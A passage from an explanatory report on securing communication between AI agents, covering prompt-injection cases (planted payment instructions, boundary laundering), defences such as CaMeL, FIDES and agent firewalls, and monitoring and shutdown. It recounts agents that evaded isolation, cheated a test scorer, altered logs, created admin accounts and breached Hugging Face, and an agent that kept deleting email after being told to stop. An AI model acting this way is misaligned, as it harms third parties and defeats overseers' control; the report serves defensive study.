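The largest group shows why checking who sent a message must stay separate from checking what the sender may do. In one case of exposed credentials, Coral put each agent's secret key in the web address the agent connected to and, by default, wrote those addresses to its logs. Louck recovered a key from the logs within 138 milliseconds of the start of a session and used it to take over the agent's access. Encrypting the connection would not have prevented this, because the server recorded the key.

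Louck calls most of these attacks "structural", meaning that they work whichever model the agent uses, and reports a 100% success rate wherever he measured them on running systems. That rate is for attackers in the right position, such as someone who can read the logs, and for platforms on their default settings. Louck established many of the flaws, including nearly all those in AP2, by analysing code instead of attacking a running system. The 100% rate is therefore evidence that a better model would not fix the flaws, but it is not an estimate of how often attackers succeed in practice.

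The attack in the paper's opening example does depend on the model. A marketplace listing includes an instruction to send payments to the attacker's account for "regulatory audit purposes". The platform always delivers the listing, but the attack works only if the agent follows the instruction. In 1,440 trials with eight models, all now old, the cheaper ones, such as GPT-4o mini, followed it 99% to 100% of the time. GPT-4o followed it 68% of the time, and three models, including Claude 3 Haiku, never did.

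Louck also built a program that sits between agents and a platform and adds the missing checks. It stopped every attack routed through it in four of the five groups. In the fifth, exposed credentials, it only issued warnings. It caused no false alarms on harmless traffic. Louck designed both the attacks and the defence, so an independent test with new attacks would be more convincing. Still, the result suggests that operators can fix many of these flaws without waiting for the platforms to change.

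### Missing rules, unused options and faulty software

A system may be vulnerable because of a gap in its protocol, a protection that nobody switched on, or a bug in its software. A company needs to know which, because each has a different fix.

Signing agent cards is optional. The insurer can sign its card today, and the claimant's agent can check the signature. But an attacker who copies the card can delete the signature, so checking signatures gives little protection if the agent also accepts unsigned cards. The agent has to require a signature from any organisation that it knows signs its cards.

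A2A does not define what an approval means. The insurer can define it for its own agents, but only a shared extension or a new version of the specification can make another company's agents interpret it the same way. A2A also has no field for the requested skill, which is a similar gap.

Both the protocol and the operator bear some responsibility for token lifetimes. A2A does not set a maximum, which Anbiaee and colleagues count as a weakness, but an operator can choose a lifetime of ten minutes. A2A Protocol's official guidance, *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*, also recommends limiting access by skill and granting only the permissions an operation needs. A company that issues broad tokens valid for a year has ignored available protections, though a stricter standard would have stopped it from issuing them.

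Coral's exposed keys were a fault in one product, which its developers can correct without changing the protocols it uses. A company that runs Coral can only restrict access to the logs and wait for an update.

Optional protections are useful because a mandatory signature would make it harder for a small company to publish its first agent, and two agents on the same machine may not need one. The case for making protections mandatory is much stronger for payments and medical records, where the harm from a forged card falls largely on a claimant who had no say in the settings.

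### OWASP and NIST

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. The seventh entry, insecure inter-agent communication, covers unencrypted channels, altered messages, forged agent descriptions and attacks that force agents to use a weaker version of a protocol. It also covers replay, in which an attacker resends a genuine message to trigger the same action twice. A signature does not stop replay because the resent message is genuine, so OWASP recommends adding a timestamp and a number that the recipient accepts only once.

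For this entry, OWASP also recommends requiring both agents to prove their identity, signing messages and checking them against a schema. The list has separate entries for hijacking an agent's goals and for misusing its identity or privileges. A company could therefore fix everything under the seventh entry and still be open to a malicious instruction that a genuine agent passes on.

NIST is at an earlier stage. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for information on how to secure AI agents. In February, the centre launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards and open protocols. That month, a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre on agent identity and authorisation proposed a project to demonstrate how companies could apply existing standards, such as the OAuth system that A2A uses for access tokens. None of these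 efforts sets requirements that an insurer could demand a hospital's agent meet.

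## Restricting what a message can carry and cause

A protocol can confirm that the claims agent sent a payment request, but not that the account number in it belongs to the hospital. The insurer could design the request without a field for an account number. The payment system would take the number from its own register of verified accounts, so the small print on the invoice could not change it.

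### Why ordinary code should do the checking

A well-worded attack can fool a filter that relies on a model, because the filter has to interpret the same text as the agent it protects. Code that accepts only whole numbers from 0 to 500 rejects anything else, however the attack is worded. Shi and colleagues describe the rise of agents as a shift of control from code, which people can check in advance, to a model's inference. Restricting what a channel accepts returns part of that control to code.

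Security researchers have developed this idea into language-theoretic security (LangSec). A program that follows LangSec checks a whole message against a grammar, a precise description of every valid message, before acting on any part of it. A program breaks this rule if it reads the amount and starts a payment before checking the rest of the message.

The grammar also has to be simple. If it is complex enough, no program can decide in every case whether a message is valid, and two programs are more likely to interpret the same message differently. For example, a program that uses American number formatting reads 1.500 as one and a half, while one that uses German formatting reads it as fifteen hundred. A grammar that allows only digits in amounts prevents this.

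No simple grammar separates harmless English from harmful English. A schema can serve as a grammar, but only if each field accepts a narrow range of values. A single "notes" field that accepts any text would bring back the problem of telling harmless text from harmful text.

### How much a claims message can carry

Suppose the claims agent sends the payment agent up to 200 tokens of free text. The insurer replaces this with two fields: a decision (approve, reject or refer to a person) and a whole-dollar amount from 0 to 500. Ordinary code adds the claim number, so the model cannot choose it. The most information such a message can carry is

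log₂(3 × 501) ≈ 10.6 bits

where one bit is enough to answer one yes-or-no question. At the 17 bits per token calculated earlier, the ceiling for the old message was

200 × 17 = 3,400 bits

Ordinary English carries much less than this, but an attacker doesn't have to write ordinary English.

The new form has no room for an account number, a discharge letter or an instruction that the payment agent might follow. It also cannot carry a self-copying attack, because the text does not fit. The insurer could tighten the form by requiring an amount of at least $1 for an approval and $0 for anything else. That would leave 502 possible messages, or about 9 bits, and would exclude contradictions such as "reject, $400".

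### Valid messages that are still wrong

If the claims agent misreads 03/04 as 4 March and sends "reject, 0", the message fits the schema, but the claimant loses money he is owed. A doctored invoice could also lead the agent to send "approve, 500" for a worthless claim. The schema limits that loss to $500 per claim, and a daily spending limit would cap the total, but neither prevents the wrong decision.

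A few bits can also reveal a secret. Ten bits can pick out one item from a list of 1,024, so a compromised claims agent could reveal which antidepressant a claimant takes through the payment amount it chooses, if someone who could see the payments knew the code. The agent and the observer would have to arrange this deliberately, which is much harder than attaching a letter by mistake.

Narrow forms also exclude useful messages. The wrist claim came to €612, more than the form allows, so even a claims agent that reads the date correctly has to refer the claim to a person. The agent also cannot explain that the date is ambiguous. The insurer could add a field with five preset reasons, such as "unclear date" or "missing document", which would carry at most another 2.3 bits. A designer would still have to think of the reasons in advance.

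### One-way channels and approved recipients

A one-way channel lets messages travel from one system to another but not back. Some high-security sites enforce this with hardware called a data diode, which has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. If the insurer made the channel from the claims agent to the payment agent one-way, a malicious instruction in an invoice could not make the claims agent extract account numbers from the payment agent. The malicious research assistant that Unit 42 built, which gained information through repeated questions, would have received no answers over such a channel.

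The payment agent also could not report that a payment had failed or ask about a claim number it did not recognise. The insurer would need a separate route for reporting these problems, perhaps to a person. A one-way channel would not stop a false approval, because approvals travel in the permitted direction.

An allowlist specifies the permitted recipients, and code blocks messages to anyone else. The insurer's claims agent might need to contact only the claimant's registered address, the translation company and the payment agent. In the ServiceNow test, a rule like this would have blocked the email to an outsider, whatever instructions the support ticket contained.

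An allowlist cannot control what a permitted recipient does next, and it does not distinguish between types of data. The payment agent is on the list because it needs payment requests, but a simple allowlist would let the claims agent send it the discharge letter too. To prevent that, the rule has to specify which data each recipient may receive.

### CaMeL step by step

An agent becomes dangerous when the model that reads untrusted text can also act on it. In 2023, Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between a privileged model, which chooses actions but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text but has no tools.

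CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines this division with information-flow control. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* how it works. Applied to the insurance claim, the process has five steps:

1. The privileged model reads only the trusted request, such as a manager's instruction to assess claim 4471 and pay it if it is valid. It writes a plan as a short program: open the file, extract the date and amount, compare them with the policy, then pay or refuse.
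2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs information from the invoice, the quarantined model reads the invoice and returns a value in a set format, such as a date.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. If the program combines two values, the result carries the restrictions of both.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as ordinary code examines the tool, the inputs and their labels, and allows or blocks the call.

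Suppose the program also takes the account number from the invoice, and the small print causes the quarantined model to return the attacker's account number instead. The attacker still cannot add a second payment or email the discharge letter to anyone, because the plan was complete before any model read the invoice. But the planned payment would go to the wrong account unless a policy in step 5 required the number to come from the verified register. The labels and policies are needed to protect the data used in each action, because separating the models protects only the choice of actions.

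An attacker can also influence which part of the plan runs. If the plan is to pay an invoice only if it is dated after 15 March, a false date on the invoice can lead to a payment. CaMeL's design permits this because both paying and refusing were in the original plan.

The protection works only if the request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, the labels are correct, and somebody has written suitable policies. If the manager copies text from a stranger's email into the request, CaMeL treats that text as trusted.

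### Gaps in the tracking and how successors address them

Tracking labels correctly is difficult. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a leak in CaMeL. In a simplified version, a program first records that a customer is rich, then changes the record if the customer's bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never labels the record as secret. If the program then sends an email only when the record still lists the customer as rich, anyone who receives the email can infer that the balance is high. CaMeL also runs inside a loop that retries after a failure, so an attacker who can observe whether each attempt was blocked could extract a secret one bit at a time.

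Garby and colleagues built a small programming language in which every operation passes labels on. Using software that checks each step of a proof, they proved that secret or untrusted data cannot influence the protected results except in ways the proof explicitly allows. One allowed exception is that such data can affect whether a program finishes. The proof covers the software that runs the agent, but not whether the data was labelled correctly.

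They tested an agent written in this language on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for prompt injection. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. The agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's completion rate. This suggests that a better design can avoid much of that loss, though AgentDojo has only 16 banking tasks.

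Another limitation of CaMeL's policies is that they examine only one tool call at a time, just before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before anything runs. Their software maps every possible order of steps in the plan and tests the map against rules. The insurer could require every payment to follow a check of the account register, and every open claim to end in a decision or a referral. If a plan breaks a rule, the software returns an example of the violation so that the model can repair the plan. The check allows for loops running any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans.

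### When one protected agent writes to another

CaMeL's original design covers a single agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested whether running CaMeL on every agent in a group makes the group safe, and found that it does not.

In their example, a user asks an orchestrator to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, a workplace messaging service. One agent reads the applicant database, where an attacker has planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. Neither the database agent's planner nor the orchestrator's sees this text. The orchestrator then puts the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. That agent treats everything in the request as coming from its user, so its planner reads the instruction and adds the email to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this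 boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to the next.

They also show that any group of two or more agents with a single untrusted source can fail in this way if the agents can put the results of one tool call into a request to another agent.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction and a set of labelled values. The receiving agent's planner sees the instruction and the names of the values, but not the values themselves. For example, the claims agent could write "pay the approved amount to the registered account" and supply the amount separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text derived from a tool's output, so the sending model does not have to decide what is safe to include.

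To measure the effect, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among groups of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. The average success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Boundary laundering caused all of the roughly nine successes in 4,745 runs against the separate CaMeL agents. The flaw therefore rarely mattered in this benchmark, whose attacks were not designed to exploit it.

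The averages also combine very different results across models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 result therefore cannot show whether CaMeL would have blocked anything, which is the weakness of success rates that Han points out. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks, adapted to the target, might succeed against GPT-5.5.

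The tests used no policies on data, so they did not measure how well CaMeL would protect an account number. They are also not fully independent, because Ilia Shumailov co-wrote both this study and the original CaMeL paper. Multi-CaMeL works only if every agent runs the same kind of interpreter. The insurer can arrange this for its own agents but cannot make the hospital's agent respect its labels.

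### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES. The agent chooses one step at a time, without a complete plan written in advance, and FIDES controls what information the agent receives before each choice.

Every piece of data has one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. When an agent combines two documents, only people allowed to read both may read the result:

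readers of the result = readers of document A ∩ readers of document B

If the claims agent and the payment agent may both read the invoice, but only the claims agent may read the discharge letter, then only the claims agent may read a summary of the two. Before each tool call, code checks that untrusted data did not influence the choice of a consequential action, and that everyone who will receive a piece of data is allowed to read it. The second check would stop the claims agent from sending the letter to the payment agent, even if no attacker was involved.

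When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it and shows the model only a name for it, which the model can pass to other tools. If the model needs a fact from the text, it can query a quarantined model, whose answer must fit a restricted format. For the wrist claim, the query could be whether the discharge letter gives an admission date on or after 15 March. A yes or no carries one bit, too little to contain an instruction. A policy can therefore allow the agent to act on the answer, though a forged letter could still make the answer wrong.

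Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without its policy checks, and none against FIDES with them. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes against the full system, but the researchers reviewed such cases by hand and excluded those where a policy had blocked or permitted the action, or where the attack only changed some text. No attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent with the same policy checks either. The checks therefore provide the security, and hiding untrusted text mainly lets the agent complete more tasks while the checks are in place.

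The labels in this test were unusually favourable because Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. An insurer doesn't know in advance where attacks will come from, so it would have to mark more data as untrusted or risk missing some attacks.

FIDES also does not prevent an observer from inferring confidential information from the agent's actions. If the claims agent contacts a psychiatric adviser only when a letter mentions an antidepressant, anyone who sees the contact learns something about the claimant. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would mean blocking almost every outgoing message once the agent had read anything confidential.

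*A2M* (2026) separately tested a defence modelled on FIDES, using an agent that ran on GLM-4.6. An attack designed to inflate the agent's costs raised them to 32.4 times the normal level without the defence and 9 times with it. Three other kinds of attack still succeeded between 11.1% and 22.9% of the time. The configuration was not Microsoft's original, so these results do not directly contradict the zero on AgentDojo, but they do suggest that security depends heavily on how an operator writes the labels and policies.

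### Firewalls between agents

CaMeL and FIDES both assume that a trusted request determines what the agent should do. This assumption does not fit a conversation with another company's agent well, because the other agent must be able to make offers and ask questions. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues propose two filters for such conversations in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*.

One filter for incoming messages uses a model to convert each message into fields from a fixed list, such as property type, price per night and cancellation terms. Ordinary code then checks every field and deletes anything the list does not allow, which limits the harm if a message manipulates the model. Names cannot come from a fixed list, so the code replaces them with labels. If an attacker names a hotel "ignore previous instructions", the user's assistant receives only "hotel_3".

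The other filter handles the user's data before the assistant receives it. It makes details less precise instead of only allowing or blocking them, replacing a home address with "the Paris area" and an age with "adult". It never receives the other agent's messages, so they cannot influence it.

The researchers tested the filters on ConVerse, the benchmark of hostile service providers described earlier. With GPT-5, attempts to extract private data succeeded 84.7% of the time without the filters and 10.2% with them. The success rate for attempts to manipulate the assistant's actions fell from 60.4% to 3.4%. Abdelnabi and Gomaa also helped create the benchmark, so attacks written by other researchers would be a stronger test.

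Privacy depends heavily on how specific the shared details are. In the travel tasks, 67.3% of extraction attempts succeeded against a simpler filter that either passed or blocked each item, compared with 5.5% for the two filters on the same attacks. Details such as an address are partly relevant to a trip, so the simpler filter passed them in full. Most of the leaks that remained with the two filters also involved too much detail. In one case, the assistant disclosed "rock climbing and scuba diving" where "high-risk adventure activities" would have been enough. Several vague details can still identify someone when combined, and the filters do not check for that.

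About three-quarters of the remaining manipulation was upselling, mostly in insurance. The provider's agent offered real products that the user did not need, and the offers fitted the permitted fields. An agent could also invent a price or a star rating. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that removing the sales language may make a false offer harder to recognise, because the assistant no longer sees the pressure that might have made it suspicious. They suggest comparing prices with a trusted source.

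### What the restrictions cost

The loss of usefulness varies widely between designs. For FIDES, the headline result is that it completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent with GPT-4o, but both had to obey the same policies. The comparison with an unprotected agent is much less flattering:

| AgentDojo tasks | Ordinary agent, no policy checks | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
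|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Some of the loss came from GPT-4o's difficulty working with hidden text. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Other failures were intentional, because several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies forbid.

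CaMeL also reduces task completion less for newer models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on 112 professional tasks that an orchestrator divided among four specialised agents. Applying CaMeL to each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for those two. Both systems also required someone to document the exact format of every tool's output, because the planner writes code to process results it cannot see.

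The firewalls appeared to hinder assistants very little in conversations with hostile agents. In travel planning, the share of required goals that GPT-5 covered fell from 96.6% to 95.6%, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash it rose from 83.1% to 96.2%. Removing manipulation can help an assistant stay on task in such conversations, but that benefit would disappear with an honest provider, so the figures may understate how much the firewalls hinder ordinary use. Travel, property and insurance also suit fixed fields unusually well, so the results may not carry over to other domains.

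All these figures come from benchmarks and simulated conversations in which researchers wrote the labels and policies for a known set of tasks. A company would have to maintain its labels and policies as its tools and products change, and the studies do not measure how much work that would take or how often a mistake would create a security gap.

### Tasks that need free text

Many tasks do not fit fixed fields or a plan written in advance. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended collaboration and programming would need many more free-text fields, which would weaken their guarantees. About 43% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks require the agent to choose its next step based on what it reads.

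Planning in advance also gets harder as the environment becomes less predictable. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner cannot see the screen, so it has to anticipate what might appear there. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks.

A common reply is that only high-risk actions need narrow channels. Agents could discuss a claim in free text as long as the payment system accepted only the two-field form. Evidence on current use suggests this is fairly practical. In Anthropic's analysis of nearly a million tool calls, only 0.8% looked irreversible. If a task involved 20 calls, each with an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about 15% of tasks would contain at least one such call, and the other 85% could proceed without the restriction. FIDES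 already allows some of this flexibility, since its policies can require a trusted source for a message's recipient while allowing untrusted text in the body.

The reply is strongest for payments, deletions and changes to permissions, which are easy to identify and have few valid forms. It is weaker for privacy, because any free-text message can disclose a medical detail, even if nobody classified the message as high-risk. Free discussion can also corrupt a decision before it enters the narrow channel. If one agent is misled by the small print into accepting a claim as valid, and then convinces the others, the form will still carry "approve, 500". The payment system therefore needs to check the facts that justify a payment, such as the dates of cover, against its own records.

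Messages are hardest to restrict in software development, because code is free text that a computer later executes. An agent cannot reduce code to a decision and an amount without losing the work itself. A company can still restrict what the code can do when it runs, for example by testing it on a machine with no passwords, customer data or internet connection.

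## Automatic monitoring, shutdown and human escalation

Cutting agents off from the internet protects a company only while the barrier holds. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had got past such a barrier, and OpenAI did not connect the attack to them until nine days after it began. A company therefore also needs a record of what its agents send and do, software that checks the record as it grows, and people who can stop the agents.

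### What a usable record contains

Suppose the invoice fraud in the wrist claim succeeds. The bank statement shows €612 going to an unfamiliar account, and an investigator has to find out where the account number came from. The insurer's record of the payment request would need six fields:

| Field | Entry for the fraudulent request |
|---|---|
| Sender | Claims agent |
| Recipient | Payment agent |
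| Principal | The insurer, under a named manager's authority |
| Content | Pay €612 to the account given |
| Cause | Text on page 2 of the hospital's invoice, which the claims agent opened three seconds earlier |
| Resulting action | The bank made the payment |

The first four fields describe an ordinary payment request. Only the cause shows that the account number came from an invoice instead of the insurer's own register. The investigator can see from the last field whether the insurer has to recover money or only correct a request that the bank refused.

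Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) designed a recorder along these lines in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. For each event, it stores the operation, its exact inputs, the files or accounts involved, the observed effects and links to earlier events. It takes these from the agent's actual calls, because an agent's description of its own work can be wrong. As with CaMeL's labels, a new file inherits the sources of everything the agent used to write it. This overstates some connections so that the recorder does not miss a sensitive one.

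In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user allows an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so a person who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it. The list of sources shows that the report came from the raw rows.

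A monitor that uses this record classifies each proposed action as allowed, a violation or unknown (when the record has a gap). In a test, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the software blocked both violations and unknowns, one agent's rate of unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work.

A record can also be incomplete. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received from OpenAI had no times for individual actions, so they had to reconstruct the times. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and agents had altered entries in about 7% of them, though every alteration they found was a small test. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the agents' board and searched the transcripts for the action that sent each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity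 on the board. An insurer could run the same check by taking 100 payments from its bank statement and looking in its record for the entry that explains each one. It should also store the record where its agents cannot change it.

### From a record to a response

An automatic monitor checks new entries as they arrive, using ordinary code for fixed fields and a language model for free text.

The monitor can then send an alert, halt the agents or escalate an action to a person. With an alert, somebody learns of a problem while the agents continue to work. A halt stops the agents before anyone is told, as a circuit breaker cuts the current. Escalation holds a single action until a person decides on it. The insurer might want an alert when an agent requests unusually many documents, a halt when payments suddenly multiply, and an escalation when a payment would go to a new account.

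Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, combines automatic blocking with escalation. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent originally asked its user to approve each command or file change. In auto mode, a model checks each action instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says this model looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action.

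Counting blocks in this way helps catch an agent that keeps looking for other ways to get the same result. A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several permission requests, and the agent then carried on with a different approach. The developer could not tell whether the agent still respected the limit.

### Why most alerts are false

*Measuring the Permission Gate* cites Anthropic's error rates for auto mode on real traffic. The check wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones. Suppose the insurer's monitor is equally accurate, and its agents exchange 100,000 messages a day, of which 10 are harmful. On an average day, the monitor produces

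real alerts = 10 × 83% = 8.3

false alerts = 99,990 × 0.4% ≈ 400

Only about 2% of the alerts are for harmful messages. If staff spend five minutes on each alert, they need 34 working hours a day to find eight harmful messages. They will probably start to ignore alerts, as Knight Capital's staff ignored their automated emails.

This happens because harmful messages are rare. If 1,000 of the 100,000 messages were harmful, the same monitor would produce 830 real alerts and 396 false ones, so about 68% would be real. The insurer therefore cannot work out from a supplier's accuracy figures alone how many of its alerts will be false.

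The monitor would raise fewer false alerts if it checked only messages that could cause harm. If 5,000 of the daily messages could lead to a payment or a disclosure, and all 10 harmful ones were among them, it would raise about 20 false alerts and 29% of all alerts would be real. This would require the insurer to identify correctly which messages can cause harm.

A long attack is much easier to detect than a single harmful message. Suppose the insurer makes its monitor so selective that it flags only one harmless message in 100,000, or about one a day, but also catches only 10% of harmful ones. A single doctored invoice would probably get through. But in an attack with 100 harmful messages, the chance of at least one alert would be above 99.99% (1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰) if the monitor's errors were independent.

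These calculations apply only to activity that the monitor examines. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode on tasks that were deliberately ambiguous about how much the user had permitted. It found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, particularly because the check did not cover file edits. Because the tasks were designed to be ambiguous, the higher rate does not describe everyday use.

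### The signals OpenAI did not act on

The OpenAI agents' board held more than 70,000 messages and files, so it should have been easy to detect. OpenAI staff did find an earlier version two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Almost everything publicly known about the company's response comes from its August 2026 technical report.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and each agent was supposed to work alone. During training, agents had been leaving each other messages on shared internal systems since May. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* highlights what the team saw but relies on OpenAI's report, so it is not independent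 confirmation.

On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop, and it continued.

The agents' activity overloaded the internal service that hosted the board, and the service failed late on 4 July. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator access to the service. They took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and fixed the known flaws over the next day. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or understand its importance at the time. The company resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July.

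Agents started a new board the next day. Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents that used it and about 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most agents that were active on the board when the attack began joined it quickly, perhaps partly because their peers had. The investigators conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could cheat it.

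OpenAI dates the breach to 11–13 July. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, an alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI's staff back to ExploitGym, and on 20 July they found evidence that their agents were involved.

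Better detection alone would not have prevented this. On 27 June, the tool worked and the responders correctly identified the message board, but they did not treat it as a reason to stop. They may have expected odd network activity from a hacking test. On 5 July, they responded to a break-in at one service by repairing it and letting the same kind of agents resume. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents.

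### Communication as a warning sign

OpenAI says communication between agents is "not inherently problematic", though it can create risk. The company trains its models to divide work and exchange information through an official collaboration tool. A rule that halted agents whenever they communicated would prevent this collaboration and most of the software development that orchestrators coordinate.

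The ExploitGym agents were a much simpler case. OpenAI had meant to isolate them, so any message between them broke the rules, whatever it contained. A monitor could have detected such a message from the sender and recipient fields alone and halted the run.

Where agents are allowed to communicate, the monitor has to check what they share, because counting messages can miss a rise in serious violations. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model in the attack, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant while serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

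The difficulty of the agents' tasks could also have been a warning sign. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. It may therefore make sense to monitor an agent more closely, or end its run earlier, when it makes no progress for a long time.

### What the outside investigators could not examine

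Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. Almost all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later, so their work supports the figures for the board and the attack but cannot confirm OpenAI's account of the decisions on 27 June and 5 July. Their agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the security breach, its own investigation and its planned remedies. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and could not run the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, but they say they noted every removal that mattered to their conclusions.

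The investigators did much of their analysis with AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which some of the agents in the attack also ran on. The model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it read. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no deliberate lies but were not confident that they would have detected them. A company that uses a model to monitor copies of that model faces the same uncertainty.

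OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have detected the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, because the monitoring examines the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, and many agents wrote openly in their reasoning that they were cheating. But nobody outside the company has tested the claim, and this incident is an easy test because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying it. Paging the team also would not guarantee that anyone stopped the agents, since staff had received an alert two weeks before the breach and let them continue.

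### Thirty minutes to respond

Under OpenAI's new response rules, monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of identifying worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

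The important change is that the new rule requires staff to pause a run after a serious alert unless they can prove the alert was false. On 27 June, the staff could let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause it if the alert had been serious enough to page them, because they had already confirmed that the message board was real.

Two 30-minute periods can still be too slow. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents posted Hugging Face's credentials to the board 26 minutes after they first extracted data from its servers. An hour is enough only if the alert comes before the damage starts, so the most dangerous actions need an automatic halt.

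Pausing by default also makes false alerts more disruptive. If the insurer applied OpenAI's rule to all 408 of its daily alerts, its agents would be paused most of the time. OpenAI limits the rule to alerts serious enough to page someone, so somebody has to judge correctly in advance which alerts are that serious.

### Stopping the agents

An AI agent may keep acting after a user tells it to stop. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who had instructed an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox and continued when she told it to stop. A dependable stop mechanism has to work outside the model, by ending the program or revoking its credentials.

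Even then, a company has to find everything that is running. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 stores that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving that family of models, but on 29 July it found another version and shut that down. OpenAI is now developing a tool to halt evaluations across the company by workload, type of agent or task.

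Agents can also leave behind material that other agents can use. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model used material from the earlier attack to regain administrator access. For the insurer, a full shutdown would include cancelling scheduled payments, revoking every credential the agents held and checking the instructions saved in their memory. The insurer could rehearse these steps in advance, because staff who first try to list every running agent during a fraud will lose time.

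### How carefully people review

Escalation helps only if the person it reaches makes a good decision. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. A related problem is approval fatigue, where people who have to approve many requests stop reading them closely.

According to Anthropic's data, Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so this rate alone does not show carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, perhaps because a plan is easier to judge or because they want something different.

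An experiment provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a programming study, without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, one permission request contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

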